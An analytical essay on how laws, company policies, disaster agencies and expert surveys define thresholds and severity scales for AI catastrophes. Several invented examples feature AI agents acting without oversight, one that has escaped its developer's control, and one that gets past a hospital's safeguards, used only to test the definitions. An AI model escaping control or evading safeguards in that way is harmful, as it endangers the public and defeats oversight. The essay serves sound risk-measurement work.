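*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. The two texts use the same numbers, so any weakness must lie elsewhere. One difference is that Anthropic's draft lists fewer sources of risk, leaving out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft that a model commits without human oversight.

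The thresholds also have different consequences. Under SB 53, a large developer must plan for a foreseeable risk to 51 people and publish summaries about it, which takes some staff time. Under Anthropic's draft, the same risk is the minimum that would let the government take a product off the market. Fifty may be a sensible figure for one of these purposes but not the other, so anyone who borrows a threshold should first check what happens when a model crosses it.

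Two of the texts provide for regular reviews, but neither review covers the severity threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The July FRONTIER Act would let an official at the Commerce Department raise the cut-offs for computing power, revenue and spending. If inflation ran at 3% a year, a threshold of $1 billion in damage would be worth about $740 million in 2025 money by 2035, without any vote to lower it. A monitoring scheme should state its money threshold in the prices of a fixed year.

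By December 2026, the debate in Congress had moved on to what the government may do about a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each let the government block such a model. The bill it favours, the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal testing centre require limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. These limits would apply before anyone could say how many people a model might kill, so they don't depend on a severity threshold.

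### Company and research thresholds

AI companies have set much higher thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gives no number for severe harm, which leaves the judgement to the company's staff.

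Anthropic has used "catastrophic" for thousands of deaths in a company policy and for 51 deaths or serious injuries in a legislative proposal. The two uses can be consistent, because a company may want to concentrate its own tests on the largest dangers and still accept a wider legal definition. But a reader who sees "catastrophic risk is low" in a company document has to check which definition applies.

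Researchers who study threats to humanity set still higher thresholds. The threshold in Noetel's survey was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković deliberately left the boundary vague. They wrote that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not be a global catastrophe, but 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would.

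Most of these definitions count an event as catastrophic if it passes either a threshold for people harmed or a threshold for financial damage, and the two are not equally hard to reach. Dividing the financial threshold by the number of people shows how much damage is treated as equivalent to one victim. This is about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured in California's definition, and $100,000 per death in Noetel's survey. The survey's threshold is 20,000 times higher than California's for people but only 100 times higher for money, so costly events without deaths will make up a larger share of the catastrophes counted under the survey's definition.

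### Three invented events

Three hypothetical events show how much the choice of definition matters. In the first, an unsupervised AI agent shuts down a region's emergency call system, and 60 people die before ambulances reach them. In the second, a similar agent causes $5 billion in losses by destroying data and equipment at several banks, but hurts nobody. In the third, an agent that has escaped its developer's control publishes the medical records of 200,000 people, who each suffer some distress and lose about $200 dealing with it.

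The legal definitions and several others describe risks rather than past events, so the table shows whether a serious risk of each event would count.

| Definition | 60 deaths | $5 billion in losses | 200,000 people slightly harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and RAISE as signed | Yes | Yes, if the losses are property | No |
| RAISE as passed in June 2025 | No, unless at least 40 others were seriously injured | Yes | No |
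| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Yes | Yes, if the losses are property | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Yes, if imminent | Yes, if imminent | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's company policy, 2023 | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No number to apply | No number to apply | No number to apply |
| Noetel's expert survey | No | No | No |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | No | No | No |

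The first event is catastrophic under New York's current law but would not have been under the bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025. Whether the second is catastrophic depends on what the $5 billion loss consists of. California excludes any fall in the value of shares, so if $4.5 billion of the loss was a drop in the banks' market value, the remaining $500 million would be below the threshold. Income that the banks lost while their systems were down is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether it was "property".

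The third event is not catastrophic under any definition with a numerical threshold. The victims lost $40 million, and they would have to lose an average of more than $5,000 each for the total to pass $1 billion. Distress counts toward a threshold only if it amounts to a serious injury. It may be right not to call this event a catastrophe, but a database of catastrophes alone would omit an event that affected as many people as live in a medium-sized city.

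Whether an event qualifies also depends on how the harm came about. Suppose the 60 people died because a hospital's AI system, supervised by a doctor, recommended the wrong doses. SB 53 would not cover these deaths, because the model did not help with a weapon, attack anyone or evade anyone's control. The laws combine a severity threshold with a list of causes, and a classification should keep the two separate so that people can count the events that killed more than 50 people and then count how many of those a particular law would cover.

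### One incident or many

SB 53 sensibly requires the harm to come from a single incident. Without that limit, almost any widely used product would count as a catastrophic risk. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, and if a model that popular contributed to one serious injury for every 10 million users, the total would pass the threshold of 50 within a week.

But the clause works badly for AI when one flaw or one campaign causes harm in many places. Suppose agents working for one gang attack 40 hospitals over six weeks, and two patients die at each. A prosecutor might count one incident with 80 deaths, while the developer's lawyers might count 40 incidents with two deaths each, none near the threshold. California's July wording would have settled the matter, because the campaign was plainly a "course of conduct", but the final wording leaves it open.

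Thefts have the same problem. An agent that stole $3 million from each of 1,000 companies would cause $3 billion in losses, but no single theft would come close to $1 billion. Slow changes, such as the gradual loss of human influence, can never meet the test because they involve no single incident.

A monitoring scheme can do better by publishing both the harm from each event and the total harm from all events that share a cause, such as the same attacker or flaw, within a stated period of perhaps 12 months. The second figure would be a simple sum over the linked event records described earlier. Requiring a shared cause excludes unconnected injuries among a billion users, which is the benefit of the single-incident clause.

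### Public information and federal activity

SB 53 also excludes some risks regardless of how many people they threaten. One exclusion covers information that a model gives out if the public can already find much the same information from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained general-purpose model). This is reasonable up to a point, because a chatbot adds little danger by repeating a poison recipe that is in every library. If foundation models counted as sources, a developer could defend its chatbot by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer.

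The exclusion is harder to apply when a model's contribution is to put facts together. The committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, and named DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. Each fact may have been public somewhere, but a beginner would have struggled to find them all, judge which were right and put them in order. Courts may have to decide whether a plan assembled from public facts is itself available "in a substantially similar form". The FRONTIER Act includes the same exclusion and also requires the help with a weapon to be "not publicly available", so the question would come up twice under that Act.

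The laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. If a US military system that used a frontier model killed 60 civilians in a lawful operation, SB 53 would not treat the risk as catastrophic. California and New York probably included the exclusion because states have limited power to regulate the federal government. The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill, so its exclusion must have another reason, and Congress may prefer to oversee the armed forces through other laws. The exclusion doesn't extend to state police or foreign governments, so the same harm from an identical system could count as catastrophic or not depending on who used it.

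An incident database has no reason to copy either exclusion. Public information and government activity both affect who is responsible, but anyone measuring how much harm AI contributes to needs those cases too. The database can include them and record how much the model added and who was operating it, so that users who need California's legal category can filter them out.

### How disaster agencies set their thresholds

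The best-known disaster database has a far lower threshold than any of the AI laws. EM-DAT, which a research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium maintains, includes a disaster if it meets at least one of four criteria:

- ten or more people died;
- 100 or more people were affected;
- a government declared a state of emergency;
- a government asked for international help.

EM-DAT's criteria decide only which events enter the database, so an event on the list wasn't necessarily a catastrophe. Researchers who want larger disasters can select them by deaths or damage. The invented emergency-call attack would easily meet the first criterion. The attack on the banks might meet none, because none of the criteria covers financial loss. The 200,000 people whose records leaked would count only if they needed immediate help in an emergency, which is how EM-DAT defines "affected".

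Even a threshold this low excludes many damaging events. UNDRR's 2015 global assessment used national records, which are more detailed than international ones, to study small, frequent disasters such as local floods and landslides. It estimated that they cost $94 billion over a decade in 85 countries and territories. Many were too small to be recorded in EM-DAT. Each killed few people or none, but together they damaged the same roads, schools and houses year after year, and a government that looked only at large disasters would have underestimated its losses. AI incidents could easily follow this pattern, with thousands of small frauds costing more in total than one large theft.

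The IPC, the food security scale that governments, UN agencies and aid groups use to classify hunger, instead defines its top level, famine, by rates. In a given area, at least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day from hunger, or from malnutrition combined with disease. In a district of 100,000 people, that death rate means 20 deaths a day, or about 600 in a month. The same 600 deaths spread over a country of 50 million would be far below the threshold.

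Thresholds based on rates would suit AI harms that can't be traced to a single incident. A country could call a disruption of health care catastrophic if a fifth of its hospitals turned away emergency patients for three days, however many attacks caused it. But IPC analysts normally need evidence on all three measures to classify a famine, whereas EM-DAT includes a disaster that meets any one of its criteria. Requiring all the conditions reduces false alarms but delays the classification. By a common estimate, about half of the roughly 260,000 people who died in Somalia's famine of 2010 to 2012 had died before the UN declared it. A definition this demanding should not be the only trigger for a response.

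Other thresholds depend on how much damage a place can cope with. When a US state requests a major disaster declaration, the Federal Emergency Management Agency considers the estimated cost of public repairs per resident. In fiscal year 2025 the benchmark was about $1.90 per resident, or roughly $75 million for California and $1.1 million for Wyoming. The benchmark is only one of several factors, but it shows that a burst dam one state could handle routinely could overwhelm another.

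A relative threshold would include an AI attack that ruined a small island's only bank, which a threshold in billions of dollars would miss. But it would also make counts harder to compare, since 30 catastrophes in small countries could involve less harm than one in a large country. For AI, it would be sensible to keep the absolute numbers as the main record and add the population of the affected area and whether it needed outside help. Anyone could then apply either kind of threshold.

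### Harm that has happened and harm that might

Famine declarations and EM-DAT entries depend mostly on harm that has already occurred. "Catastrophic risk" is about harm that might occur, and for that a number of deaths is not enough. A risk threshold also needs a probability and a period. In symbols, a risk is too high if

P(H > T within t) > q

where H is the harm, T is the severity threshold, t is the period, and q is the highest chance that people are prepared to accept. SB 53 fixes T at 50 people or $1 billion. In place of t and q it has only the words "foreseeable and material", so one company could treat a chance of 1 in 100 over a model's lifetime as material and another could use 1 in a million per year. Both could publish a truthful statement that their model posed no catastrophic risk, and nobody could compare the two.

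Industrial safety offers a more complete example that uses the same number of people. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as an intolerable risk if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 per year. Here T is 50 deaths, t is a year and q is 1 in 5,000.

Suppose that testers could estimate the risks from two AI models:

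| | Chance of the event in a year | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Model B | 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 0.06 |

Under the British rule, Model B's risk is intolerable and Model A's is not, because Model A's chance of 1 in 10,000 is below the limit. Yet Model A would kill over 1,600 times as many people on average. A single pair of numbers is not enough for both cases, so a regulator would need a stricter limit for larger events. If the acceptable chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 100 million per year, and Model A's risk would be 10,000 times that.

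The period matters just as much, because a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year adds up to about 1% over ten years. If 20 developers each had a model at that level, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event would be about 2% per year, even though each developer could truthfully report 0.1%. Someone therefore has to assess the combined risk from all models as well as the risk from each one.

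Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is a reasonable way to decide about one product but a poor basis for monitoring. A model expected to cure more diseases could carry more risk and still pass, so counting the models that pass would do little to show whether the danger is rising.

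The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft limits the period but does not set a probability. Suppose evaluators found a 10% chance that a model would help someone cause a million deaths within five years. An official might conclude that this was not imminent and that the government had to allow the release. A developer might argue, with some justification, that governments should not ban products on the basis of five-year forecasts, which are often wrong. Still, a rule that gave both a probability and a period would let them argue about the evidence instead of the meaning of "imminent".

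Nobody can estimate these chances for AI the way engineers do for pumps and valves, which have long records of failure. A figure like 1 in 5,000 would suggest far more precision than anyone has. Evaluators can still give a range, such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 over the next year", and state whether the upper end crosses the limit, which is much more informative than calling the risk "material".

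### Low thresholds or high ones

Low thresholds produce more data. As a rough illustration, suppose that the number of AI events which kill more than some number of people falls in proportion to that number, so that events with over 100 deaths are a tenth as common as those with over ten. There would then be 20,000 events above 50 deaths for each one above a million. If society had to wait for events above a million deaths before it could learn anything, it would learn far too late. (The real pattern for AI is unknown, and the largest events may have causes that never appear in small ones, so small events can also give false comfort.)

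A low threshold also lets officials act earlier. An agent that kills three people by shutting down one hospital may have used a method that would work on 300 hospitals, and officials can warn the others only if someone has recorded the first incident.

The main argument for high thresholds is that people have limited attention. An official can read five reports a year closely but will skim 5,000. Every report also takes time that the developer's safety staff could have spent on testing. More than 100 people die on American roads on an average day, and if officials called every AI event with 51 serious injuries a catastrophe, the public might no longer pay attention to the word by the time an event killed 50,000. Noetel's survey also needed a high threshold, because experts thinking about a bad data breach would otherwise have been answering a different question from those thinking about human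 extinction.

These arguments conflict only if a single threshold has to serve every purpose. Part of the FRONTIER Act already uses separate ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable "critical safety incident" require no harm. A developer would have to tell the government about a loss of control that hurt nobody, while stronger powers would depend on the much higher standard of catastrophic risk.

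For monitoring, the threshold for entering the database should be low, perhaps ten deaths or serious injuries, 100 people in need of help, or $10 million in losses. Near misses should be included based on the harm they could have caused. Each record would give the actual numbers of deaths and injuries and the financial losses. Legal and research thresholds could then be labels, such as "above 50 people" or "above a million", calculated automatically from those numbers and updated whenever a threshold changes, as California's did from 100 people to 50.

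## Comparing different kinds of harm on one scale

A threshold divides events into two groups, but it doesn't help analysts compare 60 deaths with a $5 billion loss or a leak of 200,000 medical records. For that, they use graded scales, which have several severity levels. For each level, the scale gives matching amounts of every kind of harm, such as a number of deaths, a sum of money and a number of people whose private data leaked, so two events at the same level should be about equally bad.

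### Three graded scales

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the events in the AI Incident Database on the 13 kinds of harm in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*. Ten come from a framework that Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase published at CSET in 2023: physical harm; damage to infrastructure, property and the environment; financial loss; malicious content; unequal treatment; and harm to civil rights, democracy and privacy. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to tell what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates all 13 harms on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic.

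Rating each kind of harm separately avoids having to decide whether a death outweighs a leak. But the counts can mislead, because one incident can appear under several harms, and "negligible" includes incidents for which nobody reported that kind of harm. As MIT points out, rating single incidents also misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, tie every kind of harm to a number of deaths. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from nuclear power and spaceflight for estimating the chance and size of accidents. Their version for AI has six levels. The table gives the lowest figure for each, as printed:

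| Level | Deaths | Damage | Out of work for a year or more | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | The Second World War |
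| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn a living | A third world war |

The deaths come from a formula. Wisakanto and colleagues multiplied successive Fibonacci numbers (each is the sum of the two before it), starting at 21, and rounded the results:

21 ≈ 20

21 × 34 = 714 ≈ 700

714 × 55 = 39,270 ≈ 40,000

The steps widen from 20-fold at the bottom to about 140-fold at the top. The stated reason is that AI harms can cascade from a local incident to a global one. This supports widening steps, but it would support many other widening sequences equally well.

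At the first three levels, the damage column works out at $10 million per death and the unemployment column at about 300 people per death. Two later entries break the pattern and are probably misprints. At level 4, 40,000 deaths would correspond to $400 billion rather than $40 billion. At level 5, the pattern gives about a billion people out of work, and the printed 15,000 is lower than the figure for level 4. Anyone who applied the table literally could rate the closure of a few large factories alongside the Second World War. (At level 6 the rate per death has to fall, because 500 million deaths at $10 million each would come to far more than all the wealth in the world.)

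For the Delphi study, Noetel and colleagues adapted the CSET framework and a set of severity scales by Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT. Their scale covers CSET's ten kinds of harm on five levels. Three of the ten are enough to show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained leak of basic data |
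| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

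A loss of $50 billion has no level on this scale, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. Noetel's team first set the start of "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but raised it after six experts tried out the survey, because estimates of some current damage already exceed $10 billion. They left "severe" as it was, which created the gap. They acknowledge this and explain that another level would have made the survey more demanding, but they could have extended "severe" to $100 billion instead. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose one of the two levels, and readers can't tell which from the published averages.

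The three invented events from the discussion of thresholds show how far two reasonable scales can disagree:

| Event | Wisakanto's scale (1–6) | Delphi scale (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on emergency calls, 60 deaths | 2 | 3 |
| Attack on banks, $5 billion lost | 2 | 4 |
| 200,000 medical records leaked, $40 million lost | 1 | 3 |

The 60 deaths are as bad as the bank losses and worse than the leak on Wisakanto's scale, but less bad than the bank losses and as bad as the leak on the Delphi scale. The rankings differ because the scales use different exchange rates between lives and money. The Delphi rate is about $1 million per death where "severe" begins and $100,000 where "catastrophic" begins, while the rate in most of Wisakanto's table is $10 million. Any common scale has such a rate, so its authors should state it openly so that readers can challenge it.

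Even scales with a common origin may not match. In June 2026, ten incidents in the MIT tracker had the top rating for direct financial harm. By the Delphi definition, each of them would have caused a loss of at least $100 billion, which is hard to believe. Either MIT's top level starts lower, or the program rated some incidents too high.

### What 272 experts expected

Noetel's team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Between rounds, they saw how the others had answered and their anonymous reasons, and could revise their own ratings.

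The experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels, according to how much harm they expected by September 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

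These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
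| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five remained above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 remained at 5% or more.

The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They thought governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI had the most responsibility to act. When all 272 experts could name up to three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity, possibly because people outside a specialism worry about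 different things from those inside it.

A "catastrophe" in these results can be the sum of many smaller harms, because the experts estimated the harm from each risk over five years. At least one of them worked with yearly totals, writing that discrimination by AI would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, which over five years reaches the catastrophic level of $100 billion. California's law, by contrast, requires the harm to come from a single incident.

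Noetel and colleagues caution that the levels may not be equivalent across harms. For example, the scale counts both a permanent authoritarian takeover of the world and a million deaths as catastrophic, but they suggest the takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths. They also describe 10% as a reference point for comparing risks and warn that small changes in the scale's definitions could move a risk across it. False information could cross it easily, since its interval already extends from below 10% to well above it.

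The intervals show how much the averages might vary with another sample of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that the whole group is wrong, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The team cites research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher chances than forecasters with good track records did. The team found its results consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which means its estimate could be 20% where a platform's is 2%.

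The lower figures in the second scenario also don't prove that the measures would work. Noetel's team kept the description short, so each expert may have imagined different policies. Risks that started high also had more room to fall.

### Why the chances cannot be added

Two of the top risks overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. Noetel and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could belong to both, although in their supplement they describe the 24 categories as designed to be mutually exclusive.

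For two risks, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The survey gives the first two terms, 21.5% and 21.0%, but not the last. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in both categories, often because of the same event. The combined chance is then 27.5%. Simply adding the two figures would count that 15% twice and give 42.5%. If every weapons catastrophe also involved a dangerous capability, the combined chance would be only 21.5%.

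With 24 risks, the uncertainty is much larger. Take 18 risks at 10% and six at 5%, which are the lowest values consistent with the summary results. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.89,

or about 89%. If they overlapped completely, so that every catastrophe also counted under the highest-rated risk, the chance would be that risk's own figure, 21.5%. The same survey is therefore compatible with a catastrophe being fairly unlikely and with its being close to certain.

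The 24 chances add up to 210%, meaning that catastrophes would be recorded in an average of 2.1 categories. This total cannot be a probability because it exceeds 100%. A single disaster could account for several categories. For example, a race between developers might lead one company to release an unsafe model that a terrorist then uses to make a pathogen. The deaths would count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

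Neither complete overlap nor independence is plausible, since a surveillance state and a pandemic are different events, but many of the risks depend on the same models, companies and laws. Noetel's team says that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and that it did not assess their joint probability. A future survey could ask experts directly for the chance that AI causes at least one catastrophe by 2030, by any route. The experts could then divide that chance among separate kinds of event, so that the parts add up to the total.

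### Why an average level misleads

Three risks in the Delphi study have the same average severity, 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%. The average doesn't show this difference because averaging counts the step from "minor" to "substantial" as equal to the step from "severe" to "catastrophic". On the physical-harm scale, the first step can mean one extra death and the second hundreds of thousands.

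Consider two invented risks:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 10% | 20% | 35% | 20% | 15% | 3.1 |
| Risk Y | 5% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 5% | 3.1 |

The averages are equal, but Risk X is three times as likely to be catastrophic. The tie also depends on the arbitrary numbering of the levels. If "catastrophic" counted as 10 instead of 5, the averages would be 3.85 for X and 3.35 for Y, although the levels would still be in the same order.

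Changes in an average are just as hard to interpret. In the Delphi study, pragmatic measures lowered the average severity by a median of 0.44. A fall of that size could come from moving 11% of the probability from "catastrophic" to "negligible" or 44% from "severe" to "substantial", though the first change could save far more lives.

In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, assessors rate the likelihood and severity of each scenario, and a table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. When several scenarios concern the same group of system features, the summary shows the highest risk level rather than an average, so minor scenarios don't dilute a grave one. But assessing more scenarios can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so a system that was studied thoroughly may look more dangerous than one that was checked quickly.

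The risk levels also compress large differences. Wisakanto's table puts Model A from the previous section (a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths) at level 5 and Model B (a 1 in 1,000 chance of 60 deaths) at level 4. That order is more sensible than the British accident rule's, but the models are only one level apart even though Model A would cause over 1,600 times as many deaths on average.

A better summary gives the chance of exceeding each level of loss. If the physical-harm column applies, the results for the two invented risks are:

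| Chance of | Risk X | Risk Y |
|---|---|---|
| At least one death | 70% | 85% |
| At least 100 deaths | 35% | 25% |
| Over a million deaths | 15% | 5% |

Y is more likely than X to kill at least one person but less likely to kill very many. An ambulance service might therefore prepare for Y first, and a national government for X. Insurers and flood engineers use the same method, plotting the chance that losses will exceed each amount. If the curve has enough points, a reader can look up the chance of exceeding any threshold, such as 50 deaths set by a law or a million set by a researcher.

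Noetel's experts estimated the probability of every level, so anyone can calculate figures like these from the published data. The results would be less specific than in the example, because each expert rated ten kinds of harm together. By a 35% chance of "severe or worse", one expert might mean deaths and another the breakdown of a democracy. A future survey should ask about deaths and financial losses separately, at least for risks where both are plausible.

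### Using only the order of the levels

Some researchers have looked for measures that need only the order of the levels. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who label incidents may agree that a financial loss is worse than an inconvenience, and that an injury is worse than both, without agreeing on how much worse. The paper adapts the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Its measure, AIH, is the area under a curve that plots the share of incidents up to each level against the level's rank. A higher value means that more of the incidents are at high levels.

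The equal steps return in the calculation, however. If straight lines connect the points, the area is

AIH = (average rank − ½) ÷ number of levels.

AIH is therefore another form of the average level. Vei and colleagues nearly say this when they note that AIH is a linear transformation of an older index based on average rank.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extended the approach to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. For each of the ten CSET harms, an incident has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the rater inferred from the description. For instance, a 2018 incident that harmed aeroplane passengers and crew has a 4 for direct physical harm and a 1 for direct malicious content.

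They first calculated AIH separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Among direct harms, malicious content scored highest (0.359) and environmental harm lowest (0.250). These values correspond to average ratings of about 1.65 and 1.0 under the formula above.

To combine the three sets of ratings, they then made a table for each harm, with a row for each severity level from 1 to 5 and a column each for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The cells contain the number of incidents. One of their indices measures how much the rows differ from one another:

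R = 1/(2 × 3 × 5²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ √[Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² ÷ āₛ²]

Here aᵢₛ is the number of incidents at level i in column s, and āₛ is the average of that column. R would be zero if every level had the same number of incidents, and about 0.462 if all the incidents were at one level. The "Lorenz zonoid" in the title is a geometric solid that represents the same unevenness.

This calculation uses neither the levels' numbers nor their order. It therefore makes no assumption about the distance between levels, but R would stay the same if someone swapped the "negligible" and "catastrophic" rows. Environmental harm came first with 0.461, almost the maximum, because nearly all its ratings were at level 1. Malicious content came last.

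Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value does not by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest that the index may help identify harms that deserve closer examination when setting priorities. It seems a poor guide for that, since it puts the harm with the lowest ratings at the top. It might help people check the scale itself, because a harm whose incidents almost all fall at one level may need finer levels or better data.

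A simpler comparison uses only the order of the severity levels. One harm is worse than another if a larger share of its incidents reaches each level, from "minor or worse" up to "catastrophic". If its share is larger at some levels and smaller at others, as with Risk X and Risk Y, we can't tell from the order alone which harm is worse. Someone then has to decide how much a catastrophe matters compared with many smaller harms, and should do so openly.

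### Steps of ten on the nuclear scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level represents an event about ten times as severe as the one below. An event two levels higher is therefore about 100 times as severe, anywhere on the scale.

An AI scale for deaths could start with level 1 at one death and increase tenfold with each level, up to level 7 at a million. This would split the Delphi scale's "severe" category, which runs from 100 deaths to a million, into four levels. Averaging the levels would still be misleading. If ten deaths and a million deaths are equally likely, the average level is 4.5, which corresponds to about 3,000 deaths, but the true average is over 500,000.

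The nuclear scale also covers near misses. Regulators can rate a failure of safeguards as high as level 3 even if it released nothing and hurt nobody. An AI scale could similarly rate an incident in which an agent broke into a hospital's network and got past every safeguard before an administrator happened to notice it.

Level 7 has no upper limit, so Chernobyl and Fukushima have the same rating although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactivity. Japanese regulators first rated three of the damaged Fukushima reactors separately, at level 5 each, and several weeks later rated them as a single accident at level 7. These problems are another reason for AI records to include the estimated harm and the links between events, as well as the level.

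### Two axes for pandemics

In 2007 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a Pandemic Severity Index with five categories, like those for hurricanes. The category depended on the share of patients who died, from under 0.1% in category 1 to 2% or more in category 5.

That share is a poor guide to how many people will catch the disease. Suppose one virus kills 1 in 2,000 patients and infects 100 million people, and another kills 1 in 20 but infects only 20,000. The milder virus causes 50,000 deaths and the other causes 1,000, yet the index would put the milder one in category 1 and the other in category 5. The share is also hard to estimate early in an outbreak, when doctors know about the deaths but not most of the mild cases, as happened in the 2009 influenza pandemic.

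The CDC replaced the index in 2014 with a framework that rates transmissibility and clinical severity on separate axes. Early in a pandemic, when data are poor, analysts rate each only as lower or higher. Later they use a five-step scale for transmissibility and a seven-step scale for clinical severity.

A chart of AI harms could have similar axes, one for how many people an event reaches and one for how badly it harms each person. The attack on emergency calls killed 60 people, while the leak of medical records did slight harm to 200,000. Both are "substantial" on the Delphi scale, but they would be far apart on the chart. They also call for different responses, since the families of the dead need individual help and the 200,000 patients mostly need a quick warning and new passwords.

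A second axis is useful only if someone measures it separately. The second axis in Stix's graph of loss-of-control scenarios added no information, because it used the same dollar figure as the first. For an intrusion campaign, investigators could count the affected hospitals on the first day but might not know for weeks how much patients had suffered. The record could show the reach immediately and list the harm per person as "lower", "higher" or "unknown" until the hospitals report.

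## Choosing indicators that can be measured

Severity levels describe harm after it has happened. To give a warning, people need indicators that they can measure repeatedly while there is still time to act. When the UN revised its hazard profiles, users wanted to know whether and when they would receive a warning of each hazard, and some asked for a new section on early signs, indicators, observation and forecasting. UNDRR and ISC found this impractical because countries run their warning systems so differently that a shared text would have been either extremely detailed or too general to use. Warning systems are also well established for weather and geological hazards but much less developed for others.

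The 2025 profiles therefore cover only one part of a warning system, namely which agencies usually monitor the hazard and what methods they use. An AI scheme could include the same field now, but for many AI hazards the monitor listed would be the company that sells the model. That company has a stake in the findings, unlike the weather services that monitor tropical cyclones.

Most of the hazards that the UN classifies as societal give no clear short-term warning, although measures to reduce the harm exist for all of them. Some AI hazards, such as a coup carried out with AI systems, may resemble them. If nobody knows of a short-term indicator for such a hazard, its profile should record that, so that readers don't mistake a lack of warnings for safety.

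### Six things to measure

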